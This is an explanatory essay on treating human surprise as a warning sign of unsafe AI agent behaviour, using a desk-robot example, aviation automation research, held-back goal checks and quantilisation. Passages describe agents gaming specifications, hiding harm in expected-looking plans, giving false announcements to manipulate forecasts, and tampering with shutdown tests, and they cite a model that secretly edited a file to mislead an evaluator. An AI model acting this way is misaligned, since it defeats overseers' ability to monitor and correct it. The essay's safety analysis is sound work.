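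If the designers had not removed the dangers they foresaw, 10% of the anticipated behaviours might be unsafe. Flagging surprises would miss these 90 behaviours and catch only 20 of the 110 unsafe ones. One in five surprising behaviours would still be unsafe. Careful design therefore makes the absence of surprise more reassuring, because an unflagged behaviour is unsafe 1% of the time instead of 10%, but it doesn't make a surprise more alarming.

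In general, let a be the share of behaviours that the designers anticipated, p the unsafe share of those, and q the unsafe share of the rest. Then:

share of flags that are right = q

share of unsafe behaviour caught = (1 − a)q / [(1 − a)q + ap]

Surprise is a sign of danger only if q is greater than p.

### Conditions for the argument to work

The second step doesn't guarantee that q is greater than p, because it concerns the number of dangers, whereas the fourth step concerns their rate. Suppose designers anticipated 100 behaviours, of which 5 are unsafe, and missed 900, of which 27 are unsafe. Most of the dangers are unanticipated, as the second step requires. But only 3% of the unanticipated behaviours are unsafe, compared with 5% of the anticipated ones, so surprise would be slight evidence that a behaviour is safe.

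If both groups start out equally dangerous, removing foreseen dangers makes q greater than p. For example, if 10% of each group is unsafe and designers eliminate nine tenths of the dangers they foresee, p falls to about 1% and q stays at 10%. The difference is greater if designers mostly imagine plans they would like, because the plans they overlook will then include more of the bad ones.

By contrast, surprise can become nearly useless as a warning when designers search hard for harmful plans. In the original example, suppose they find and remove 18 of the 20 unsafe behaviours they had missed. The agent is now much safer, but only two of the 82 remaining unanticipated behaviours are unsafe, so only one flag in 41 is correct.

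DeepMind (2019) described a way to carry out part of this search with a learning agent. In earlier methods, a person judged what the agent had already done, so the agent had to reach an unsafe state before it could learn that the state was unsafe. DeepMind's system instead generates hypothetical behaviour and learns from a person's feedback on it before the agent acts. This lets people anticipate some behaviour that they would otherwise have missed, provided that the system generates it and the person giving feedback recognises the danger.

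The results also depend on the assumption that all behaviours are equally likely, but agents choose some behaviours more often than others. An inventive planner that has found a loophole might pick each of the 20 unsafe, unanticipated behaviours five times as often as any other behaviour, because its objective favours them. In that case, 56% of flags would be right, and they would catch 92% of the unsafe behaviour. A language-model agent that usually takes the normal route might instead choose each unanticipated behaviour a tenth as often as an anticipated one. One flag in five would still be right, but the flags would catch only 18% of the unsafe behaviour, because most of it would be anticipated.

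Finally, the observer needs a definite forecast. A visitor who gives the drawers, the shelf and the floor equal odds won't find any of them surprising. Even an observer with a forecast may misjudge how likely things are. If nine in ten unanticipated behaviours surprise the observer, and so do one in 20 anticipated ones, there will be 135 flags, of which about 18 are right, a rate closer to one in seven than one in five.

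### Why a forecast is easier to obtain than a statement of values

The desk owner could spend a week listing everything the robot must not damage and still forget the envelope with a phone number on it. But the owner can write down a forecast for the three plans in a minute, and include an "anything else" entry to cover whatever they didn't think of.

The owner can also check the forecast, which implies an average surprisal of 0.48 bits a morning. If the robot uses the drawers on 70 of the next 100 mornings, the shelf on 29 and the floor on one, the actual average is 1.17 bits, so the owner has misjudged the robot. No similar test can establish that a list of values is complete. A hundred mornings without harm might mean only that the robot has not yet affected anything the owner left off the list.

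People who are shown a behaviour can often say whether it is harmful, even if they cannot state their values in full, and DeepMind's method relies on this. If a robot has three plans, asking people whether each one is harmful is clearly better than measuring surprise. But nobody has time to judge every plan of an agent with millions, and a forecast can help decide which ones a person should look at.

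However, a forecast that is easy to obtain may not be relevant. A probability doesn't measure whether an outcome is good, so the forecast can replace a statement of values only to the extent that the four steps hold.

### The risks of modelling people

If the owner writes down the forecast and a separate program compares it with the robot's plan, the robot needs no information about the owner. But designers might prefer a robot that predicts for itself what would surprise people. That robot would contain what *Thoughts on Human Models* calls a human model, a model of people's preferences, judgements or other thinking.

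The essay's main objection is that such a model makes audits less trustworthy. Its example is an AI that designs a transport system for a city. The developers test it on invented city data, and the designs look good. This is fairly strong evidence that the designs are good if the AI knows about transport but not about people. It is weaker evidence if the AI also knows what people approve of, because the AI may have found a design that merely looks good. The essay compares this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

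The same thing can happen with surprise. In the calculation, only 9 of the 900 unflagged behaviours (1%) are unsafe. But if an agent can predict the flags and its objective favours those nine, it can choose one of them every time. For example, a desk robot that knows its owner expects to find the papers in the drawers could cram them in, crumpled and out of order, and shut the drawers, so the owner would see nothing unexpected.

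The essay also considers programming mistakes, such as a sign error that makes a robot designed to minimise surprise look for the most surprising plan instead. More seriously, a small design change could turn a system with an accurate model of people into one that manipulates them, because the model lets it infer which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. A detailed model of the owner might create this risk, although a table of three probabilities creates little.

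Keeping the forecast outside the agent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If developers revise an agent each time it surprises them and stop when the surprises stop, they may end up with an agent that does harm in ways that look expected. The essay considers this pressure weaker because it acts only when people audit and redesign the system, rather than throughout the system's own search. The essay doesn't present its arguments as decisive, and it concedes that people may struggle to specify useful tasks for a system that doesn't model people at all.

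### Automation surprise in aviation

The closest tested precedent comes from airliners, whose pilots supervise automation that flies much of the route. In a 1997 handbook chapter, Sarter, Woods and Billings wrote about "automation surprises", in which an autopilot surprises the crew by acting or failing to act. Woods and Sarter summarised this research in 1998, drawing on surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots described these surprises with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

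Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three things coincide:

- The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction.
- The pilot's mental model of it has gaps.
- The automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Crews generally noticed a misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the cockpit displays. By then there might be little time to recover. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents, although it studies the agent's own surprise rather than a person's. It warns against letting rules of thumb that emerge while the agent is running determine when it calls in a human, because the harm may come first.

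According to Woods and Sarter, most cockpit surprises had no significant consequences, but a few contributed to near misses or accidents. Skilled crews usually corrected the problem, and serious trouble generally required another factor, such as fatigue or poor communication. Wen gives the Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example of the worst outcome. A sensor fault activated an automatic system that pushed the aircraft into a dive and kept the pilot from pulling up.

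De Boer and Hurts reported a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots in *Automation surprise*, and De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the results further in *Models of Automation Surprise*. Each pilot experienced about three surprises a year, or roughly one in 110 flights, based on the median of 28 flights a month. In 90% of cases the surprise did not lead to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. Only one case, or 0.5%, involved damage to the aircraft. De Boer and Dekker estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

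One surprise in ten was a correct warning if an undesired state counts as unsafe, and one in 200 if only damage counts. But De Boer and Dekker don't report the rate of undesired states on flights without surprises, which would correspond to p in the formula, so we can't tell from the survey whether trouble was more likely on flights with surprises. The survey also relied on volunteers' memories, and pilots who died in crashes could not take part. Landman (2017) also describes automation surprises as frequent and mostly inconsequential, but cites the same survey, so this is only partly independent support.

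Another difficulty is that surprised people may often suspect a machine when they have misunderstood how it works. In 63% of cases, the pilots named a system malfunction as one of the causes of their surprise. De Boer and Dekker think the automation was usually working as designed and the pilot had misunderstood it, because aircraft systems must meet strict certification requirements. They did not investigate the individual events, so this is an inference. Even so, 59% of the pilots said the surprise had not changed their trust in the automation at all.

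### Comparing the pilot's model with the autopilot

Rushby developed a way to find such surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain armed "altitude capture", which tells the autopilot to stop climbing at a chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the capture setting was already disarmed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm", and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

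Rushby describes the autopilot as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and the rules for moving between them. He then writes a second state machine for what a pilot might reasonably believe, namely that capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot cancels it. The two agree if the real autopilot is set to stop at that height exactly when the pilot's model predicts that it will. A program called a model checker tries every possible order of events and reports any sequence that leads to a disagreement. It found this one in 0.24 seconds:

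| Event | Autopilot's mode | Autopilot's capture setting | Capture in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climb at set rate | Off | Off |
| Pilot arms capture | Climb at set rate | On | On |
| Aircraft nears the height | Levelling off | Off | On |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Climb at set rate | Off | On |

In the third row the settings differ, but the aircraft will still stop where the pilot expects. In the fourth row it won't.

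Repairing the design revealed further problems. Leveson and Palmer had found the original fault by hand and proposed changes. When Rushby made those changes, the model checker found that selecting "altitude hold" would now disarm capture, which the pilot would not expect. After he reversed part of the repair, the checker found that pressing the capture button a second time during the levelling-off manoeuvre would not cancel the capture. He then made the autopilot ignore the button at that point, and the checker examined all seven remaining states and found no disagreement.

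Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by allowing the pilot's belief about capture to flip at any moment. This produced many disagreements. He then added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and had the pilot check it before touching the controls. With both in place, the autopilot did what the pilot expected after each of the pilot's own actions.

The method finds surprises, but a person has to decide whether they are dangerous. For the "altitude hold" problem, Rushby thought several behaviours were reasonable and had to choose one. He also dismissed a disagreement that could arise while the forgetful pilot was doing nothing, because it would not affect the result of any later action.

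The example is tiny, and Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. He also had to guess the pilot's beliefs, though he suggests that training manuals and specialists in human behaviour could supply plausible ones. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes models of people as considerably harder to develop than models of machines or their surroundings. Rushby later helped combine the exhaustive search with simulation in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013).

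The desk robot is simple enough for Rushby's approach. Suppose the owner thinks that it can only lift papers. Before the robot had moved any, a program that compared this belief with the builders' description would find a sequence in which the robot pushes papers off the desk but the owner's model still has them on it.

### From autopilots to learning agents

Surprises should be common with an agent that has a high-level objective, because such an agent closely fits Woods and Sarter's three conditions. It acts without step-by-step instructions, its owner only partly understands how it works, and the owner gets no feedback while away.

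The low rate of damage is less likely to carry over to AI agents. Airline pilots are trained, watch the aircraft and can take control, and 89% of those in the survey noticed the surprise themselves. AISI's staff were not watching live for unsanctioned actions when agents went beyond their cybersecurity exercise. A larger share of surprises may end in harm when nobody is ready to intervene.

Aviation also links surprise to danger in a different way from the four-step argument. The aircraft in Rushby's example climbed too high because the captain misunderstood the autopilot and gave it an unsuitable command. Dobbe cites Leveson's view that accidents often happen when a human or automated controller's model of a process doesn't match the process itself. In such cases the misunderstanding helps cause the accident. But a robot that sweeps papers onto the floor while its owner is out does the damage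 without any mistaken command from the owner during the task. The aviation evidence therefore gives less support than it first seems to for treating surprise as a sign of danger in agents that work alone.

Rushby's method is also harder to apply to trained agents. Wang and Pinto note that engineers can model a machine because they designed it, but nobody wrote down the rules that a trained agent follows. Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer who has only the agent's past behaviour may be unable to rule out any of its possible decisions in a new situation. Further training can also change the agent so that earlier comparisons no longer apply. Developers could run the agent many times in simulation and compare the results with people's forecasts, but this would cover only the situations they thought to simulate.

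The agent's surroundings are easier to describe because engineers build them. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the instructions ruled out internet access, and a program could have checked the actual network against them without predicting anything about the models.

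## Surprise without harm, and harm without surprise

An alarm triggered by surprise would flag unexpected but harmless behaviour, such as AlphaGo's 37th move, and miss harmful behaviour that looks normal. In the hypothetical calculation with 1,000 behaviours, four in five flags were false alarms, and the alarm missed nine of the 29 unsafe behaviours.

False alarms waste an inspector's time. They do more harm if people block whatever surprises them, because blocking also removes the inventive solutions people wanted from a high-level objective.

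### Clever solutions and exploited specifications

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse how failures of AI systems might grow into catastrophes, but they say that an unexpected strategy does not imply an unacceptable outcome. The strategy may satisfy both the formal objective and the people who set it. It may also score well by exploiting a missing constraint or a weakness in the measurement, so someone has to investigate which explanation fits.

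They also prove a small result that helps explain why surprise deserves attention. Suppose the agent's score for every available plan is within ε of the human's own evaluation. Then the human's evaluation of the highest-scoring plan is at most 2ε below that of the best available plan, because the score can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. If ε is one point, the desk owner loses at most two points, however strange the robot's plan is.

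The word "every" matters because designers can compare the score with their own judgement only for plans they have thought of or tested. A surprising plan has often not been checked this way, so it is worth examining even though it may be excellent.

A commenter on Gillen's blog post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) doubts that any system can block exploits of a specification without also blocking clever solutions. He argues that the two don't differ in structure, and that people call an unusual solution clever if they like the result and an exploit if they don't. Losing some clever solutions might be acceptable for the sake of safety, but designers should know that they are losing them.

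Gillen replies that plans differ structurally in whether they exploit a gap between the stated goal and the actual goal. Designers can detect this if they have information about the actual goal.

The commenter is right about an alarm that uses only a forecast. Suppose the owner assigns a probability of 0.001 each to the sweep and to the robot sliding all the papers, still in order, onto a tray. Both plans take ten seconds and carry about 10 bits of surprisal. Telling them apart requires the further fact that the owner wants the papers to stay in order. Gillen's proposal is a way to supply such facts.

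### Holding back part of the description

The proposal uses a technique from machine learning. A model can "overfit", meaning it matches its training data but fails on new data. Developers therefore keep some data out of training, and if the model also does well on that data, it has probably learned a real pattern.

A goal such as "hot coffee on the desk" is too short to divide in this way. Gillen therefore starts by describing the goal more fully than seems necessary:

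1. The designer describes the desired result, the kind of plan that should produce it, and its later consequences.
2. The designer gives the planner only some of these descriptions. In the coffee example, the planner receives "In 5 minutes, user has hot coffee on desk."
3. The planner produces a plan to satisfy that description.
4. A program compares the plan's predicted consequences with the descriptions that the designer held back.
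5. If the plan fails any of them, the agent doesn't carry it out, and the designer reworks the goal.

Gillen holds back nine descriptions for the coffee:

- The building's use of energy, water and gas stays within normal limits.
- There are no loud noises in the house.
- The number of people in the house stays the same.
- The plan doesn't change how many people will visit over the next week.
- Electromagnetic radiation stays at about its usual level.
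- People nearby spend about as much money as usual.
- No information that could lead someone to act leaves the building.
- The robot boils the water in the kitchen kettle.
- The robot uses the coffee grounds in the cupboard.

A plan that passes is good evidence because the planner wasn't trying to satisfy the held-back descriptions. Designers can ruin that evidence if they keep adjusting the goal until a plan passes, because the descriptions then effectively become part of the goal.

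A robot that orders coffee from a café would fail at least five of the nine checks. It would send out information, spend money, bring a visitor to the door, and leave the kettle and the coffee grounds untouched. Some users would object, but others would be delighted.

The commenter later explains that including a held-back description has no downside when it states something the user really wants, such as quiet, but rules out unexpected solutions when it states only how the user expects the robot to do the job. Gillen agrees that his post may have included too many such expectations, though he points out that an expectation can also be a desire. For example, he both expects and wants coffee-making to be quiet. The kettle looks more like a mere expectation, since a robot that heats the water in a saucepan because the kettle is broken has done nothing wrong.

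The commenter approves of holding back descriptions that seem redundant, provided the organisation responds seriously to a failed check, perhaps by replacing whoever wrote the goal and starting again. He compares this to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1986 account of the software for NASA's space shuttle. An independent group tested the finished programs as though it were a customer. Engineers treated any error found that late as very serious and studied how it had arisen.

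### A planner that knows about the check

Gillen thinks the main flaw in this basic version is that a planner may know about the check. It could then look for a plan that passes the check while still exploiting the goal.

His answer is to make the check part of the agent's goal. Let g be the stated goal, q the held-back descriptions, and h the statement that g is correctly specified. The agent's full goal is "if h is true, pursue g; otherwise shut down". To find out whether h is true, the agent works out the plan that a planner would produce if it pursued g alone and had no information about any check. If that plan would satisfy q, the agent takes this as evidence for h and pursues g. If not, it shuts down.

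Gillen compares this to a medical test. Patients don't falsify their results, because they need the truth to decide what to do next. The agent likewise needs to know whether h is true to know what its goal requires. For this to work, the agent has to treat h like a fact about the past, which it can discover but not change. Gillen admits that building such a belief into an advanced AI could be very difficult. As a precaution, he would make the agent value shutting down more than achieving g. If the agent could rig the test, it would rig it in favour of shutting down, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous.

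Another commenter objects that the agent could still have a reason to tamper with the test. To be useful, the agent must prefer some plan A⁺ to another plan A. If it is indifferent between A and shutting down, it prefers A⁺ to shutting down, so it gains by helping A⁺ pass. If it is indifferent between A⁺ and shutting down, it prefers shutting down to A, so it gains by making A fail. Gillen answers that the agent can prefer one result and still not interfere, as patients do with medical tests, because knowing the truth about h helps it achieve its goal.

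Whether that answer works depends on what h refers to. If h refers to something independent of the test, tampering gains the agent nothing, just as a patient who alters a laboratory report still has the disease. But if h is true simply because a program returned "pass", an agent that changes the program's output also changes whether h is true.

The proposal also assumes that the imagined planner doesn't discover that it is part of a test. Gillen finds this reasonable because game-playing programs routinely predict an opponent's moves without this problem. He reports no experiments and writes that the proposal probably has fatal flaws.

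### Hazards that everyone expects

Suppose the desk robot breaks a mug on one morning in five and its owner knows this. Each broken mug then has a surprisal of 2.3 bits, while a harmless stack of papers on the shelf has 3.3 bits. An inspector who started with the most surprising events would look at the stack of papers before the broken mug.

Exploits can be just as familiar. DeepMind (2020) compares specification gaming to a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers. Teachers know that some students will do this, so they need a rule against copying and a way to detect it, rather than an alarm that responds to surprise. A list of forbidden outcomes works well for dangers like these because somebody has already thought of them.

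Deliberate misuse is another example. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. A thief who tells a robot to empty someone else's desk isn't surprised when it obeys, but the desk's owner would be. This is a reason to get forecasts from people other than the one who gives the instructions.

### Harm that the observer cannot see

People can only be surprised by what they believe has happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked from the camera's angle as if it were holding it. The evaluators thought they saw the grasp they had hoped for and gave the hand positive feedback.

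Lang and Forré describe each behaviour by a set of features, each with a true strength and a strength that the evaluator believes it has. The evaluator's feedback depends on the beliefs:

feedback = sum over all features of (believed strength × value of the feature)

In one example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice, so they believe the strength of "vulnerability" is zero in all four. Their feedback would be the same whether they valued a vulnerability at −10 or +1, since either value is multiplied by zero. A system that tries to infer the evaluator's values from this feedback could conclude that vulnerabilities are good.

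Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, solves the problem. For example, if valid code is worth 2 points and the evaluator gives the new piece −8, a vulnerability must be worth −10. This inference works even though the evaluator misjudged another piece, provided that the evaluator's beliefs about each piece are known. In practice the system would have to estimate those beliefs, and Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models for this. Their work is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion.

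Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps a system learn what people value, but it doesn't show the evaluator what they missed. Suppose a letter slips behind a drawer while the desk robot is filing the papers. The owner sees an empty desk and closed drawers, and records the result they expected, which has a surprisal of 0.15 bits. The owner could detect the loss by counting the sheets before and after filing, but not by making a better forecast.

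### Surprise that fades with familiarity

A second sweep surprises the owner less than the first, and in the same way any harmful habit can come to look normal. Suppose the owner estimates the chance of a lost letter from the record so far, using the formula (losses + 1) / (mornings + 2). After 98 mornings without a loss, the estimate is 1 in 100. The robot then starts to lose a letter every morning:

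| Morning since the losses began | Forecast probability of a loss | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 6.6 bits |
| 3rd | 2.9% | 5.1 bits |
| 4th | 3.9% | 4.7 bits |
| 10th | 9.2% | 3.4 bits |
| 33rd | 25% | 2.0 bits |

An alarm set to 5 bits goes off on the first three mornings and then stays silent, although the robot loses as many letters as before. If the owner dismisses those alarms because a single letter seems unimportant, he or she will get no more of them.

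One remedy is to keep comparing behaviour with the original forecast, so that each loss still carries 6.6 bits of surprise. The alarm would also keep responding to harmless new habits, so someone would have to update the forecast to include them. That should happen only after someone has decided the habits are acceptable, since repetition alone is no reason to accept them.

The table illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence of how quickly real people get used to AI agents. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process on a much larger scale, in which people and institutions hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose influence, without any single disaster. Each stage might differ too little from the last to surprise anyone. They present this loss of influence as a possible path, and add that delegation doesn't cause it if people can still reverse the delegation.

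### Agents that change what people expect

An agent can avoid surprising people by changing its behaviour or their forecast. The desk robot could announce at 8:50 that it will put the papers on the floor while it tidies the drawers. If the owner believes the robot and raises their probability of papers on the floor to 0.9, the surprisal falls from 10 bits to 0.15.

A good assistant would make this announcement if it were true, and the owner could then object. But if the robot doesn't intend to tidy the drawers, the announcement silences the alarm while the papers stay on the floor.

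Some evidence suggests that AI systems can mislead the people and programs that judge them. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which language models led evaluators with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and code. In another experiment they cite, a model secretly changed a file, and a simulated evaluator believed that the model had completed a checklist. This evidence is indirect, because the systems changed beliefs about finished work rather than forecasts of future behaviour. But an agent rewarded for being unsurprising would have an incentive to influence forecasts too. Russell made a similar argument that software rewarded for clicks will learn to make its users more predictable.

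Designers can make this harder by recording the forecast before the agent communicates with the forecaster, or by getting the forecast from someone who has no contact with the agent.

### Expected behaviour within a safety bound

If people can expect something unsafe, a robot that does what they expect will sometimes cause harm. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that hands someone a box. The person expects the robot to put the box at a nearby spot A, but the robot might knock over a cup beside it. Knocking over an empty cup would hardly matter, but water spilled from a full one could cause an electric shock, so in that case the robot should use spot B, which is farther away.

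Like other explicable planning, their method uses the robot's own model and the human's model of the robot. A policy π is acceptable if, in every state s,

V_R(π, s) ≥ δ × V_R(best policy, s)

Here V_R is the expected total reward according to the robot's model, and the designer sets δ between 0 and 1. Hanni and colleagues assume that people expect the behaviour they believe is best, so the robot looks for the acceptable policy with the highest expected reward according to the human's model.

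Suppose δ is 0.9 and spot B is worth 100 points. If the cup is empty, spot A might be worth 98, which is above the limit of 90, so the robot uses A as expected. If the cup is full and A is worth only 60, the robot has to use B.

Some policies match expectations better in one state and worse in another, so there may be no single best one. The exact version of the method finds every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats overall. It first discards any action that would break the limit even if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. It then starts from the robot's own best policy and searches through successively worse ones, abandoning a line of search when it breaks the limit. A faster version starts from the same policy but keeps only changes that bring it closer to the human's expectations, and returns a single policy.

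In a small simulated world with a cliff, a robot with 16 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁶ possible policies, about 4.3 billion. With δ at 0.9, the exact search examined about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found three suitable policies. The faster search examined 19 and found one of the three in less than a second. For larger worlds, Hanni and colleagues grouped similar states together and had the robot act the same way throughout each group.

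In the cliff world, the human wrongly believed that the robot might slip and expected it to stay far from the edge. The method chose routes at a moderate distance. In a second simulated world, the robot collected gold coins in a cave while avoiding a monster. The human expected it to take one coin and keep well away from the monster, but the robot found a longer route that let it collect both coins at a fairly cautious distance. The human was too careful in both worlds, so these results show that the method can balance caution against efficiency, but not that it can protect people from unsafe expectations.

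A test with a real robot comes closer to that. A user wanted a napkin and expected the robot to put it beside her plate. She didn't realise that a vase of water restricted the robot's arm and that the arm might knock it over. The most efficient safe plan was to leave the napkin beside the vase, away from her plate. With δ at 0.85, the robot instead moved its base closer to her and put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase first. Both plans put the napkin where she expected it without the risk of knocking over the vase.

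The safety limit is only as reliable as the robot's reward function, because Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour earns a low reward. Suppose the desk robot earns 100 points minus one for each minute it takes. The drawers earn 90 points, the shelf 97 and the floor 99.8. With δ at 0.95, the limit is 94.8, which excludes the drawers as "unsafe" and allows the floor. The robot would use the shelf, since the owner expects that more than the floor. With δ at 0.9, the limit is 89.8, so the drawers just qualify and the robot would use them. The owner's expectations make up for a bad reward function here, since the safety limit allows the sweep in both cases.

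The limit also makes sense only when the best achievable reward is positive. If the best policy earns −10 and δ is 0.9, every acceptable policy must earn at least −9, which is impossible.

### Adding a second signal to surprise

*Regret Dominates Surprise* proposes that an agent should respond to its own surprise according to a second signal, called regret. Engineers list the outcomes they anticipate, and a monitoring program flags any observation that differs from these outcomes by more than a fixed margin.

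The regret score lies between 0 and 1:

regret = the smaller of 1 and P × S / T

P equals 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of prompts the agent has recently given the user. S combines how slowly the user responds with how often they refuse or abandon a task. T is the user's trust, which starts at 1 and falls as regret accumulates.

In the main example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medication. The resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, which gives an S of 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, regret is 0.27. After five, with T at 0.6, it is 0.56. A sixth would raise it to about 0.65 if T stayed the same. The agent's response depends on both signals:

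| Regret | Surprise flag | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Off | Continue as normal |
| Below 0.6 | On | Slow down, gather information, or notify someone without stopping |
| From 0.6 to a critical level | On or off | Interrupt the task or switch to a safe mode |
| At or above the critical level | On or off | Hand over to a person |

The researchers ran 100 simulations of 100 steps each to compare the full design with two simpler ones. They kept the surprise flag off throughout, to represent a broken sensor:

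| Design | Runs that ended in silent failure | Steps until the first intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0% | 4.1 |
| Regret score with T fixed | 34% | 28.7 |
| Surprise only | 96% | 72.0 |

The comparison shows that a second signal is useful when the first one fails. It doesn't show how well a working surprise signal would perform, because the surprise-only design had nothing to respond to. The researchers also chose the probabilities that determined how the simulated users behaved.

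In a second test, the researchers applied the rule to recordings of AI models attempting 208 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm collection. The rule would have raised Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate from 84.1% to 90.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 95.5% to 100%. Five other models had refused fewer than 7% of the tasks, and the rule would have changed their rates by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers had assigned a severity to each kind of harm beforehand, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright, so part of the score came from their judgement of what was dangerous. The refusal rates don't show how many harmless tasks the rule would have blocked.

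Without such a judgement, the regret score mostly measures friction with the user, such as slow responses and refusals. An owner who has left the room gives neither, so the score would stay low while the desk robot swept the papers onto the floor.

### When to check and when to halt

A check means that a person or program examines the behaviour, and a halt means the agent stops until someone allows it to continue. Surprise alone usually justifies a check rather than a halt, because most surprising behaviour may be harmless. The check should compare the behaviour with what people want, as Gillen's best held-back descriptions do. For the desk robot, that means checking whether the papers will stay in order and the laptop intact.

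A halt before the check is complete makes sense when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the behaviour is unsafe, L is the harm it could do before the check finishes, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose one in five surprises is unsafe, it would take the owner 60 minutes to sort the papers after a sweep, and a halt would cost 5 minutes. The expected harm is 12 minutes, so the robot should halt. If the robot puts the papers on the shelf, the probability of harm might be 2% and the papers might take 10 minutes to put back. The expected harm is then only 12 seconds, so the robot can carry on and the owner can look later.

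The decision therefore depends as much on speed and reversibility as on the number of bits. A ten-second sweep has to wait for approval, but if the robot works slowly and can undo each step, L is close to zero and even a very surprising plan needs only a check.

Some events should cause a halt even if everyone expects them. An agent that breaks a firm requirement, such as a ban on contacting outsiders, should stop however low the surprisal is.

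Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot that freezes while pouring boiling water may do more harm than one that finishes, and a pilot who suddenly gets control may not have time to understand the situation. For such tasks, designers need to prepare a safe way to stop, such as putting the kettle down first. After a halt, someone should find the cause before the agent resumes. Designers who just make the alarm less sensitive until it stops going off repeat the mistake of adjusting the coffee goal until a plan passes.

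## Agents designed to stay within human expectations

Designers can use the forecast to shape the agent's choice of plan, instead of raising an alarm after the agent has chosen. An option that people consider very unlikely then stays fairly unlikely, however well it scores.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simple version in *Quantilizers* (2016), which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. The designer supplies a base policy that assigns each option a probability, such as how likely a person is to choose it. The agent ranks the options by its objective and takes options from the top until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

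Suppose the desk robot uses its owner's forecast as the base policy and speed as its score, with q at 0.1. The floor is fastest, with a probability of 0.001, and the shelf is next, with 0.099. These add up to 0.1, so the robot ignores the drawers. It divides both probabilities by 0.1 so that they add up to 1, then chooses the shelf 99% of the time and the floor 1% of the time, whereas a full optimiser would always choose the floor.

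The same division by q limits the expected harm. Let D(a) be the base probability of option a, Q(a) its probability under quantilisation, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The agent either drops an option or divides its base probability by q, and it may keep only part of the last option that fits. So Q(a) is at most D(a)/q for every option, and

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy

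The proof works for any h, so the designer doesn't have to know which options are harmful. If a sweep costs the owner an hour of sorting and the other plans do no harm, the choice of q has these effects:

| q | Drawers | Shelf | Floor | Average clearing time | Average sorting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.3 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 3.0 minutes | 36 seconds |
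| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.001 (full optimiser) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 seconds | 60 minutes |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 saves more than six minutes a morning and adds about half a minute of sorting. Reducing it again to 0.01 saves only another 15 seconds but adds more than five minutes of sorting.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a better score. If a rule multiplied some option's probability by more than 1/q, the bound would fail if all the harm lay in that option. Quantilisation achieves the best score within this limit by giving the top options as much probability as the limit allows.

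A quantiliser limits how often it chooses improbable plans, including brilliant ones, but it doesn't stop or ask when a plan is surprising. AlphaGo's 37th move had a one in 10,000 chance of coming from a human, so a quantiliser with human play as its base policy and q set to 0.1 would choose it at most one time in 1,000 from the same position.

An agent satisfied with a fairly good plan might build a full optimiser to do its work. According to MIRI, quantilisation can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base policy, because quantilisation then limits delegation too.

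### When quantilisation helps

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base policy. If the people the robot imitates drop the laptop on one morning in ten, the robot with q at 0.1 might drop it every morning.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true value of an option into the score that designers wrote down and a hidden part that they left out. The theory works well if the hidden part is never positive, so that options can be worse than their scores but not better. Otherwise, quantilisation can lose benefits that nobody thought to score. For example, someone who files papers in drawers may find an unpaid bill, but a robot that always puts papers on the shelf or the floor never will. If the hidden benefit of an option can be as large as c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is nine times c when q is 0.1.

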